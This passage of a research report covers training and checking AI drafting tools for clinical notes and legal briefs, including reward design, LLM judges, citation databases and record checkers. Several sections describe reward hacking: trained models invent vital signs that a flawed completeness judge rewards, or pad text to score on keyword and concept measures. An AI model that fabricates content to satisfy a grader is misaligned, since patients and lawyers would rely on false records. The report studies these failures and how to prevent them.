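The last two follow the Oracle Health design, and the team also trained a model on those two alone. The table shows results on 44 real visits to a Thai clinic. Every model used the same instructions to list and rank facts before writing. "Important" facts are those in the top three levels.

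| Model | Statements supported (%) | Facts included (%) | Important facts included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, no extra training | 87.0 | 46.6 | 52.9 |
| Trained on completeness and support | 88.3 | 63.5 | 71.8 |
| Trained on all five rewards | 89.4 | 64.0 | 72.1 |
| All five rewards, synthetic conversations | 89.6 | 69.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.4, no extra training | 98.3 | 62.6 | 74.6 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the two older rewards. The other three raised the share of important facts by only 0.3 points, which is too small a gain to be meaningful on 44 visits. One likely reason is that the importance reward scores the labels in the list, not the choice of facts in the note. A note that omits an allergy loses no more reward for completeness than one that omits an irrelevant remark. A more direct design would reward the share of important facts, which Kalavantavanich and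 colleagues used only as a test measure.

After training, the small model's notes included more of the facts than GPT-5.4's, but about 10% of its statements lacked support, compared with 2% for GPT-5.4. Again, two of the rewards were also the main measures. The team checked its LLM judges against only one physician and did not run a user study in which physicians evaluated the finished notes.

In a further experiment, the team trained the same model to match the wording of a reference note. The reward was a standard measure of word overlap, which ignores completeness. The share of supported statements hardly changed, but the share of facts included in the notes fell from 42.5% to 35.7%.

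All of these figures are based on transcripts that people typed. When the team substituted transcripts from speech recognition, every model did worse. The support score was 72.7 with all five rewards and between 65.1 and 69.9 with the two older ones. A hospital's drafting tool would normally work from automatic transcripts, so the lower figures are a better guide to how it would perform.

### Rewards for medical terms

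A check that takes fewer resources looks for medical terms instead of whole claims. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes two systems from Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) that write SOAP notes directly from audio. The systems entered a competition that ranked notes by medical-concept F1. This score uses a medical vocabulary and a program that recognises medical names to find the concepts in a note, then compares them with those in a reference note.

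TalTech first trained its models on example notes and then used concept F1 as the reward in a variant of GRPO. The second stage raised the smaller model's score from 0.496 to 0.547 on validation data. Both systems won their categories, with final scores of 0.543 and 0.563.

A model could try to raise this score by listing every plausible condition, but Olev and Alumäe argue that theirs did not. The notes averaged just under 300 words, much like those of other leading entries, and the larger model's concept precision (0.59) stayed above its recall (0.54). An LLM judge compared the notes with the transcripts and found only 0.08% of the larger system's claims unsupported, the lowest rate in the competition. The judge scored only the submitted systems, not the models before reward training, so it is unclear whether the reward helped or hurt on this measure. The conversations used for the ranking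 were synthetic, and a language model had written the reference notes.

Concept matching also ignores most of the information a sentence gives about each concept. "Chest pain" and "no chest pain" contain the same concept, and so do furosemide 40 mg and furosemide 400 mg. Across the 21 entries the judge scored, Olev and Alumäe found that systems with higher concept F1 also tended to have fewer unsupported claims (rank correlation −0.93). That supports using the score to compare systems, but a model trained on it for longer might learn to raise it without writing better notes.

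Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond N-grams*, combined term matching with an LLM judge to train a 3-billion-parameter model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The low-level part of the reward measures word overlap with a radiologist's report, adds a bonus for medical keywords and checks the format. The semantic part comes from a judge that compares the two reports for accuracy, relevance and completeness. The balance between them shifts during training:

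r = α · (low-level reward) + (1 − α) · (semantic reward), with α = max(1 − t/10,000, 0.1)

where t is the training step. At the start, only the low-level reward counts. At step 5,000 the two parts have equal weight, and from step 9,000 the judge has 90% of it.

Reports generated early in training show why the judge was necessary. One described widespread shadowing in the lungs and also stated that the lungs were clear, yet its overlap score was high. The keyword bonus adds to this problem because it rewards a term anywhere in the generated report, even if the radiologist's report doesn't contain it. The total bonus is capped, but it still doesn't depend on whether the report is true.

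The model scored 0.544 on a measure of how well the findings and anatomy match the reference when the balance shifted during training, compared with 0.525 when both parts had equal weight throughout. Wang and colleagues credit the gradual move from basic facts to diagnosis. But the shifting version also ended with much more weight on the judge, and they did not test that weight from the start, so the higher weight alone may explain the gain.

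The size of the judge mattered on one of the three test sets. There, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave slightly lower word-overlap scores than no judge (0.133 to 0.135, against 0.138), while one with 30 billion gave 0.157. Even a strong judge in this design checks the draft only against the reference report, not the X-ray, so a draft that correctly reports a fracture the radiologist missed may lose reward.

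### Clinicians' judgments as a reward

None of these four rewards includes a score learned from clinicians' choices between drafts. Jhaveri and colleagues note that expert preferences are scarce for long medical texts. They describe one project, Llama-Clinic, that combined AI and human feedback. Part of its method used DPO, with a note from Google's Gemini as the better text and the current model's note as the worse one. No clinician compares the two notes, so the "preference" is an assumption that Gemini writes better ones. Jhaveri and colleagues judge that such methods work well for style but do little to enforce factual accuracy.

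Dandapanthula and colleagues developed envelope sampling, a method for choosing which drafts clinicians review when they can review only a few. Several of the researchers work at Abridge, which makes software for drafting clinical notes. The clinicians' scores correct an LLM judge, which then supplies the reward for training the drafting model.

### A judge that rewards invented vital signs

Their experiment began with a judge that scored notes for completeness. The judge gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of nine elements, including vital signs, and divided the total by 18. Under the rubric, a note could earn points for documenting vital signs even if no one had stated them.

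In one conversation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. The judge scored the draft 18 out of 18, although it listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, a breathing rate of 16, a temperature of 98.6°F and an oxygen saturation of 98%.

Of 64 notes from the starting model, only one (1.6%) contained three or more invented vital signs. At that rate, a random sample of eight notes would include no such case about 88% of the time, so an expert who reviewed them would probably not discover the judge's worst mistake. Training would then make invented vital signs common, by the mechanism explained earlier for fabricated citations.

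### Which drafts go to the expert

Envelope sampling has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the drafting model against the uncorrected judge. The copy learns to write what the judge overrates, so those faults become frequent enough to find.
2. Have the copy write new notes and select some of them at random, favouring notes that the copy itself was less likely to write.
3. Ask an expert to score the selected notes, and use the scores to correct the judge.
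4. Go back to the original model and train it against the corrected judge.

The second step guards against a different mistake. If the judge underrates some good notes, the copy will have almost stopped writing them, and its typical output will give no hint that anything is wrong. Favouring its rarer notes brings some of these back. For texts as long as a clinical note, the selection rule is approximately

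probability of keeping a note = 1 / (1 + s/s₀)

where s is the probability that the copy assigns to the note and s₀ is a threshold. The rule keeps a note at the threshold half the time and a note ten times as likely only 9% of the time. Notes far below the threshold almost always stay in. In the clinical experiment, the team set the threshold so that about 80% of notes passed.

The reasoning behind the method is a limit on how much a developer can lose by training on the corrected judge instead of on the expert's own scores:

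loss ≤ (β/2) · C · V

The loss is the difference in expert score after subtracting the drift penalty, and β is the training pressure, as before. V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining errors on the kind of drafts the expert reviewed. C measures how poorly the reviewed drafts could cover what the trained model will write. It is the maximum, over all drafts, of the probability that a trained model writes the draft divided by the probability that the draft goes to the expert.

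Suppose we treat all drafts of one type as a single draft, and that notes with invented vital signs would make up 20% of a trained model's output. If they make up 1% of the notes under review, the ratio of the two percentages is 20. If they make up 10%, the ratio is 2, and the limit on the loss is ten times lower for the same V.

The trained model's output depends on the corrected judge, so nobody knows in advance what it will be. The method therefore considers every reward within a certain distance of the current judge's and minimises the largest C that any of them could produce. Reducing V is a separate task, which depends on how well the labels correct the judge. The guarantee holds only if the expert's scores and the corrected judge's both lie within that distance of the current judge's. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify this.

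### Results with eight labelled notes

The experiment used Qwen3-4B as the drafting model. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, served as the expert in place of a physician, scoring each selected note and counting its errors. A related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rewrote the judge's rubric using eight scored notes, which came from the starting model in one version and from envelope sampling in the other. The team trained the drafting model with DPO for up to 128 updates, repeated the procedure three times and tested each trained model on 16 new conversations.

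| Measure | Untrained model | Eight notes from the starting model | Eight notes from envelope sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness according to the original judge (0 to 1) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

Ordinary sampling produced the model that the original judge scored highest, but GPT-5.6 Terra scored that model lower than the one before training. Envelope sampling avoided this decline but barely improved the notes over their starting quality, so its benefit here was to make training safer.

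The rewritten rubrics help explain the difference. All six include new rules against unsupported claims, but the three from envelope sampling gave the lowest score to any invented numeric vital sign, while the three based on ordinary samples only capped or reduced the score. One of the latter also gave 0 for vital signs if the conversation contained none and normally limited a false claim to 1 point, so a model could still gain by inventing a blood pressure.

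The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 19.8% figure runs from 4.7% to 42.2%, and 26 of the 38 faulty notes behind it came from a single run. The fall from 1.6% to 1.0% is not evidence of improvement because it compares one note in 64 with two in 192. After only 32 updates, both versions had a rate of 0.5%.

A less prominent test gave a weaker result. The team took the rubrics from one of the three runs and repeated only the training, with two new random seeds and 64 updates. Envelope sampling led to 10 faulty notes out of 128, and ordinary sampling to 15. At the same stage of the original run, the counts were 0 and 13 out of 64. Envelope sampling again produced fewer faulty notes, but a better rubric evidently did not prevent invented vital signs every time.

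The effect of label choice is clearer in the trivia experiment, where the team could calculate the result of training exactly. The judge rewarded agreement with a user's wrong belief. With 256 labels on answers from the starting model, the trained model would still be wrong in more than 33% of cases, compared with 2.1% with 256 labels from envelope sampling. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 random draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling.

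A developer may not need the full method. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that in the clinical task it was enough to label notes from the copy without favouring the rarer ones. Favouring rarer notes mattered in simulations where the judge overrated several rare faults by different amounts. A team building a drafting tool could therefore start by training a disposable copy against its judge and having clinicians read the copy's output.

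The team did not test whether clinicians' labels would work as well. GPT-5.6 Terra had instructions to count each invented vital sign separately, so it was looking for the error that the judge rewarded. A physician without that instruction might overlook an invented blood pressure of 120/80, and the rubric would then keep its fault even if the physician had reviewed the right notes. The team used a language model because physicians could not review the thousands of notes in the experiment, but a physician could supply the eight labels needed for each correction of the judge.

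## How well citations can be checked automatically

Checking a citation means confirming that the source exists, its details are right, any quotation is exact, the source supports the statement, and the source is still valid. Each of these checks needs different data, and some can be automated far better than others.

In *Abbey v. United States*, an appellate brief cited a 2001 Fifth Circuit decision, *Vela v. City of Houston*, as "216 F.3d 659", which means that the opinion starts on page 659 of volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. *Vela* is a real decision about overtime pay, but it is in volume 276. In a second, hypothetical example, a drafting tool writes a leaflet for parents that says the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, and cites Andrew Wakefield and colleagues in *The Lancet*, 1998, volume 351, page 637. Every detail of the reference is correct,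 but the claim is false and the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

### Does the source exist?

A program can look up US case citations using the free service of CourtListener, a database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the service accepts up to 64,000 characters of text at a time, or about 50 pages. It finds the case citations, corrects non-standard abbreviations and searches for each one among 18.1 million citations. For each, it returns the code 200 for a match, 300 for several possible matches, 404 for a well-formed citation with no match, or 400 for an unknown series, as in "33 Umbrella 422". It does not look up statutes or law journals.

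Looking up a citation in a case database is a much stronger test than checking its format, which all 12 case names in Sahoo and Shenk's audit passed. But a 404 error does not prove that a case is invented. Many US opinions never appear in a printed series and have only a number from Westlaw or Lexis, the main subscription databases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%, and most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a journalist who tried a checker built on CourtListener and got the same error message for real Westlaw-only cases as for cases the journalist had made up.

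The same Princeton researchers asked eight ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the citations. In drafts by the best GPT-4o version, 1.23% of the citations checked were fabricated or had the wrong case name, compared with 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. If 6.57% of a tool's citations are fabricated and CourtListener lacks 10% of the genuine ones, more than half of the unmatched citations will be genuine. This estimate is rough because a model may cite fewer unpublished opinions than a lawyer does.

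A language model that can also search the web may resolve some of these cases. The researchers gave five models access to CourtListener and web search and tested them on brief excerpts with planted errors. The test set also included 129 genuine citations missing from CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24.0% of them, and Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9%. GPT-5 confirmed a 1996 order by finding its Westlaw number in a document on a law school's website. It caught every invented citation, while the weakest model caught 58%.

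Coverage also depends on the country. Canada's free database, CanLII, has most court opinions, but Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII does not allow automated agents.

A program can check medical references by searching PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature, or Crossref, which holds publishers' records for articles with a DOI (a permanent identifier). Both contain the *Lancet* paper, but they lack some sources a clinician might reasonably cite, such as a hospital's own protocol. A missing record again means only that the source is unconfirmed.

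### Are its details right?

A fabricated citation can use the volume and page numbers of a real case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case that starts on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A program that looks up only the numbers would accept this citation, so the check also has to compare the name, court and year with the record.

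For the *Vela* citation, a lookup of 216 F.3d 659 will find either nothing or a different case. A second search by name and year should find the opinion in volume 276, and the program can then suggest a correction instead of reporting a fabrication. Human drafters also make this kind of error, and the Princeton tests found more than ten in the original briefs.

Comparing names produces false alarms when the program matches them too literally. The checker that LawNext describes rejected genuine cases because the brief used standard abbreviations such as "Dep't". GPT-5 caught 97.1% of mismatched names in the Princeton test.

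Page references within an opinion are hard to check automatically. Lawyers usually cite the exact page that supports a statement, but official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free databases often lack them. GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong page numbers, and the best of the five models caught 25.5%. Even a better model would need access to the paginated text to fix this.

### Is the quotation exact?

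Once a program has the full text, it can search for the quoted words with a fixed rule. The rule has to ignore line breaks and allow for the brackets and ellipses that mark a writer's changes. A language model is worse at this because it can easily overlook a change that preserves the meaning. When the Princeton researchers replaced one or two words of a quotation with near-synonyms, GPT-5 missed 17.4% of the changes and two of the other models missed about two-thirds.

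A small misquotation can change the legal rule that a brief attributes to a court. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a citation checker from the legal software company Filevine and some errors it found in real filings. One brief quoted a court as requiring fault "of the sanctioned party", when the court had written "of the deponent".

An exact quotation can also mislead. Another brief in the same article claimed that an appeals court had held "100% healed" policies unlawful. The phrase was in the opinion, but only where the court described the plaintiff's own request to return to work. Similarly, a leaflet could quote the words "association between measles, mumps, and rubella vaccine and the syndrome described" from the *Lancet* paper and pass an automatic check of the quotation, even though the paper says just before them that the study "did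 not prove" this association.

### Does the source support the statement?

An LLM judge has to compare the statement with the cited source. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 model configurations on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Each judge saw the passage containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no page. Verma created errors by replacing the cited source with an unrelated case, another case cited in the same document, or a different page of the same case.

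The judges caught 93 to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74 to 93% of the cases cited elsewhere in the same court opinion. They did much worse when only the page was wrong, as these four examples show.

| Judge | Opinions: wrong page caught | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: wrong page caught | Briefs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
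| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

When judges missed a wrong page, they tended to accept it because it was on the right topic. This matters for drafting tools because a model that misuses a real case will probably cite one on the right topic. Telling the judges to check that the cited page supported the claim raised the share of wrong pages caught by 7 to 36 percentage points, but also produced more false alarms, which are sound citations that the judge flagged.

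Some apparent misses may be correct, because a neighbouring page can support the same statement. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection and agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88% of the time. The errors were also planted, so the figures measure what judges can detect rather than how often they would fail on a drafting model's own mistakes.

In the Princeton test, GPT-5 caught 84.0% of misrepresented holdings, while the other models caught between 50 and 56%. The GPT-5 figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because many of the test items came from a set of 300 statements of which 258 were wrong, and a model that tends to flag statements as wrong would do well on them. Across all types of error, only 47.6% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a real error.

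### How judges compare with experts

The main medical evidence comes from SourceCheckup, a system that splits a model's answer into statements and uses a language model to check whether the cited source supports each one. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), doctors labelled 284 pairs of statements and sources. SourceCheckup's verdicts matched the doctors' consensus on 88.0% of pairs, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average.

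The judge looks about as reliable as a doctor, but the comparison slightly favours the judge because a consensus smooths out individual mistakes and is easier to agree with than another individual. The agreement rate also doesn't separate false passes from false alarms. The 12% disagreement rate amounts to about 34 pairs, and a developer needs to know how many of those were unsupported statements that the judge accepted.

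The legal evidence is thinner. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that audits legal answers claim by claim. To test it, two law-trained collaborators on the project labeled 148 assertions without seeing the tool's verdicts. The paper concludes that the tool's flags are reliable but that its labels, such as "partial" or "unsupported", are only advisory. It also notes that a claim like "no court has accepted this argument" may have no source for any such tool to check.

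A judge should fail the leaflet's statement about autism because the cited paper disclaims it. If the paper had claimed to prove the link, the judge would have found support for the statement, even though a report on 12 children could not establish such a cause. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates the question of whether a source supports a statement from whether it is adequate for the intended use, which depends on factors such as study design and population.

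### Research tools that search real databases

Connecting a drafting tool to a legal database makes it invent cases less often, but it can still misinterpret real ones. The Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) put over 200 questions to commercial research tools and checked the answers by hand. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a proposition. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. The study tested 2024 products, so these figures are out of date.

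Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports a newer comparison, using answers collected in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians scored answers to 200 questions without knowing which system had written them. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) averaged 80% on accuracy where they gave a response, the same as ChatGPT. They scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. Neither Lexis nor Westlaw took part, and vendors could withdraw before publication, so the comparison cannot show whether the tools in the Stanford study have improved.

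### Is the source still valid?

A court can overrule a case years after deciding it. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and labels how each treated it. The best known are Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw. For *Vela*, a citator would show whether any later court had rejected or limited its reasoning. LexisNexis (2025) describes an "At Risk" signal in Shepard's for cases that relied on a decision since overruled.

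In the standard independent test, from 2018, law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three citators had labelled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs, according to Legal Tech Monitor. The failure rates, counting both missed and wrongly described treatment, were 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for Bloomberg's BCite.

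Many of these errors concern mild treatment, such as a court explaining why an earlier case does not apply. But the sample also included four cases that the US Supreme Court had overruled. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), a review of Hellyer's article, notes that each citator mislabelled at least one of the four, and one mislabelled three. Hellyer's sample could not reveal negative treatment that all three services missed.

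Language models don't yet offer a clear improvement. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested four models on 239 of Hellyer's pairs, giving each model the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case. The best model chose the right one of five categories 79.1% of the time and recognised 21 of the 30 cases that a later court had invalidated. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025), which describes an earlier trial for a free citator, found only one model that caught over 90% of overruled Supreme Court opinions, and at least a fifth of that model's "overruled" labels were wrong.

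A developer might combine the two by giving an LLM judge the citator's entry. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found a serious problem with this approach in a study of internet standards rather than law. Their judges saw summaries of an old standard and its replacement, and had to say whether an answer citing the old one was out of date. For 24 such answers, the judges also saw a record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

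Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations from the summaries alone, but only one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. Warning the models that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the first three. It also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer standard had amended but not replaced. If models that check legal citations behave the same way, they will help least where a citator has a gap, which is where a second check is most needed.

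In medicine, the equivalent of a citator is retraction data. PubMed marks retracted papers, and Crossref distributes a database of retractions compiled by the organisation Retraction Watch. A lookup today would flag the *Lancet* paper, but the journal took 12 years to retract it in full. The lookup would also flag a leaflet that cites the paper to explain why it was wrong, and it would miss most outdated findings, because journals don't retract a sound study when a larger one contradicts it.

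### Citation checks in a reward

An existence check is accurate enough to serve as a gate in training if the developer decides how to treat unmatched citations. If the check rejects them and the database lacks 10% of genuine citations, a motion with five genuine citations passes only 59% of the time. The drafting model would learn to favor cases in the database, which is usually acceptable. Letting unmatched citations pass is riskier because the check would then miss fabricated unpublished opinions, as described earlier.

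A rule-based check of names and quotations is also suitable as a reward, but it may lead the model to paraphrase instead of quoting, which leaves more for the support judge to decide.

Rejecting a draft if any citation fails the check is a poor way to enforce that sources support the claims they are cited for. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flags 11.9% of sound citations in briefs, so a motion with one sound citation would pass 88% of the time, but a motion with five would pass only 53% of the time. Training would then favour motions with fewer citations. Rewarding the share of supported citations removes that incentive but can encourage the padding that Hu and colleagues saw.

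False passes are the greater concern. If this judge's errors were random, training would keep about 71% of the learning signal on briefs and 45% on court opinions, by Gupta and Joshi's rule. But automatic judges tend to pass citations to pages that are on the right topic without supporting the claim, so training would push the drafting model towards citing relevant cases for things they do not hold.

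The computation a check needs also limits what a reward can include. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 averaged 16.9 search and reading steps per excerpt and reached the 30-step limit on more than a third of the excerpts. That many steps may be reasonable for checking one motion, but not for checking every draft in a training run.

### Citation checks before release

At release, a citation the checker can't match should be sent to a person with access to Westlaw or Lexis rather than counted as a fabrication. A wrong name or an altered quotation can be sent back to the drafting model with the correct text.

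The work of checking support depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose 5 of 100 citations in a set of briefs are unsupported, and the judge performs as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on wrong pages in briefs. It will flag about four of the five, along with 11 sound citations. A lawyer who reads only those 15 has much less to read but will miss about one unsupported citation. If the firm can't accept that, someone still has to read the other 85.

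Tools in actual use may flag more citations. Filevine ran its checker on briefs from 68 matters in which a judge had already identified suspect citations. According to Legal Tech Monitor, the checker flagged 38.2% of 2,073 citations for review, and 8.4% as severe. Filevine reports that it caught the defects the courts had found. Every matter in the sample had a known problem, so the test cannot show how many citations the checker would flag in a clean brief.

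Validity is the only one of the five answers that can change after training, or between drafting and filing. A model trained last year may have learned to cite a case that a court overruled last week, so the citator or retraction lookup has to run again on the day the document is filed or sent.

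## How well figures and required clauses can be checked automatically

To check a figure or a clause, a program needs a source specific to the document, such as the patient's record, the invoices supporting a claim or the rule that lists what a consent form must contain. A citation checker, by contrast, can use the same case-law database for every brief.

### Copying, calculation, units and choice

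A drafting model can copy a figure incorrectly, miscalculate it, give it the wrong unit or date, or report the wrong figure altogether. Two documents show how a program would check for each error: the discharge summary of the patient with heart failure, and a damages schedule listing the sums a homeowner is claiming because their new roof leaked.

To check the summary's potassium value of 3.4 mmol/L against the laboratory system, a program has to match the patient, the test and the time as well as the number. A search for "3.4" anywhere in the patient's record might find an albumin result of 3.4 g/dL and pass a wrong potassium value.

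A damages schedule might list $18,400 for repairs, six weeks of temporary housing at $950 a week, and $3,250 for furniture, and give the total as $28,350. A program multiplies 6 by 950, adds the three items, gets $27,350 and flags the total. The arithmetic is reliable, but extracting the numbers is less so, and a program that skips a row will get the wrong sum.

A program must convert units before comparing figures. The patient's creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL equals about 141 µmol/L. A program that compares only digits would reject the correct "141 µmol/L" and accept the incorrect "1.6 µmol/L". Dates can also be ambiguous. If she goes home on 27 February 2026 and needs a blood test in one week, the test is due on 6 March, but a US reader would take "6/3/2026" to mean 3 June.

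The choice of which figures to include is the hardest to check. If the homeowner's file contains a quote for $18,400 and a later invoice for $16,900, either would pass a check for figures copied correctly from the file, but which one belongs in the schedule depends on what the law lets the homeowner recover. In the medical summary, 3.4 is the right potassium value, but the next doctor may also need to know that it was 4.1 a week earlier.

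Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, show how much models and physicians can differ in which facts they include. They had two 70-billion-parameter models write discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays and used another language model to compare these with the physicians' own summaries. The physicians had included 6,301 facts that earlier notes supported. The general-purpose model left out 4,210 of these and added 3,574 supported facts that the physicians had not included. The medically trained model left out 3,601 and added 4,829. A check against the notes would pass all of the added facts, whether or not they belonged in the summary.

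Copying errors are less common in the available tests, but some are dangerous. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a system recorded 2,160 items from simulated medication histories and got 46 wrong. Nine errors were in dates of birth and eight were in a drug's strength or form, including a 145 mg product recorded as 160 mg. A lookup would catch these errors if the pharmacy or hospital already had the correct details.

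### Comparing clinical text with the patient's record

Many figures appear inside sentences, so a checker has to interpret the text around them. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system that splits a text into statements, searches the patient's record for relevant facts and has an LLM judge label each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. The researchers tested the system on 13,290 statements from accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays. Physicians had written some of the accounts and a language model the others. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the researchers derived a consensus from their labels.

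| Statements from model-written accounts | VeriFact's agreement with the consensus | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

The paper's abstract compares the 92.7% with the 88.5%, but one figure is for sentences and the other is for single claims. VeriFact does about as well as a clinician on single claims and better on sentences, though comparison with a consensus slightly favours it, as it did SourceCheckup. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a later result of 93.2% for the best configuration of a record checker.

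These averages depend heavily on the many statements that the record plainly supports. For individual claims from model-written accounts that at least one clinician had labelled as not supported, agreement among clinicians was only 34.0%. Selecting claims this way automatically lowers agreement, but the figure still suggests that clinicians often disagree about the statements a checker is meant to catch. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* notes that some language models extract up to 2.6 times as many facts as others from the same sentence. That would also change a claim-precision score, since the number of claims is its denominator.

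Dates show the same gap between overall agreement and agreement on errors. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels for events in timelines of psychiatric patients' care with labels that two clinicians had verified. Agreement was 0.986 on correct events and 0.669 on errors, where 1 means the labels match exactly.

MedVAL, another Stanford project, trains models to grade how dangerous the errors in a medical text are. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write texts with different amounts of deliberate error. They kept the examples where a second assessment matched the intended amount, then trained other models on them. Twelve physicians graded 840 test outputs, many with planted errors, on a four-level risk scale.

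On the simpler question of whether an output was safe to use, training raised the average F1 from 66.2% to 82.8%. Most of the gain came from small models. GPT-4o scored 85.8% before training and 84.9% after. The trained GPT-4o still passed about 21% of the unsafe outputs and flagged 9% of the safe ones. On outputs graded by several physicians, agreement among them was 0.754 for safe versus unsafe and 0.848 for the four levels. This agreement measure corrects for chance and F1 does not, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the models matched the physicians. Aali and colleagues also compared F1 directly on 90 outputs, and GPT-4o came within their five-point margin of a single physician.

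MedVAL compares an output with the text it came from, such as a conversation or a radiology report, rather than the whole patient record. It could catch a wrong dose in a summary of a conversation, but not a dose the patient misremembered.

### When the record is wrong or incomplete

A figure can match a record that is wrong. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, and Chung and colleagues note that records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text that clinicians copied from older notes. If a nurse enters a patient's weight as 86 kg instead of 68, the check will accept 86 kg in a draft and reject the correct weight.

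The error can also enter before anyone writes a record. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products that draft notes from recorded visits. In simulated visits with 20 interpreter errors, one product carried 11 into the note and the other carried 12. In 10 of those errors, the interpreter misreported the patient's words; one product carried over 8 of these and the other carried over all 10. Checking the notes against the interpreter's English would miss these errors.

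Correct statements may be missing from the record too. Dua and colleagues found support in earlier notes for only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the physicians' discharge summaries, compared with about 65% of the facts in the models' summaries. Part of the gap arises because the dataset consists largely of intensive-care notes and lacks notes from other wards. Physicians also make decisions at discharge that no earlier note contains, such as changing a drug or arranging a follow-up visit.

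A gate that rejects unsupported statements would therefore reject most of these physicians' summaries. If used in training, it would teach the drafting model to leave out the plan. A developer could limit the gate to test results and past events, and ask the physician to supply or confirm the plan.

### Four questions about a clause

Someone first has to establish that the document requires a particular clause. The clause then has to be present, adequately worded and consistent with the rest of the document.

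The US rule 45 CFR 46.116, *General requirements for informed consent* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), lists what researchers must tell people before they join a study. It covers research under federal rules, not consent to ordinary treatment. Suppose a hospital invites the patient with heart failure to join a 12-week trial of a new diuretic. The elements below come from the Office for Human Research Protections' *Informed Consent Checklist*.

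| Element | What a program can confirm | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the study is research, with its purpose and duration | The statement is there, and the duration matches the study plan | Whether the patient would mistake the trial for normal care |
| Procedures, including any experimental ones | Every procedure in the study plan appears in the form | Whether the patient could tell what will happen to her |
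| Reasonably foreseeable risks | Every risk in the study plan appears in the form | Whether the plan omits a risk or the form plays one down |
| Alternatives, if any | The form has a section on alternatives | Whether a suitable alternative exists for these patients |
| Confidentiality of records | The statement is there | Whether the hospital will keep its promise |

A draft consent form that says side effects "are generally mild" passes a check for a section on risks, but that wording is inadequate if the drug can cause a dangerous fall in potassium. A program can extract figures and catch conflicts between them, such as a stated duration of 12 weeks and a visit scheduled in week 24. It is harder to catch conflicts in meaning, such as a promise of confidentiality on one page and permission to share records with a sponsor on another.

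The rule also requires language the patient can understand, according to Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)*. A program can measure sentence length, but short sentences can still confuse the patient.

Which elements apply depends on the study. The checklist includes alternatives only "if any" exist, and a drug trial may also fall under the Food and Drug Administration's separate consent rule, which has its own exceptions (eCFR, *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, 2026). Checklists also go out of date. The revised version of 45 CFR 46.116 requires a form to begin with a concise presentation of key information, so a form can contain every element in the table and still not meet the current rule.

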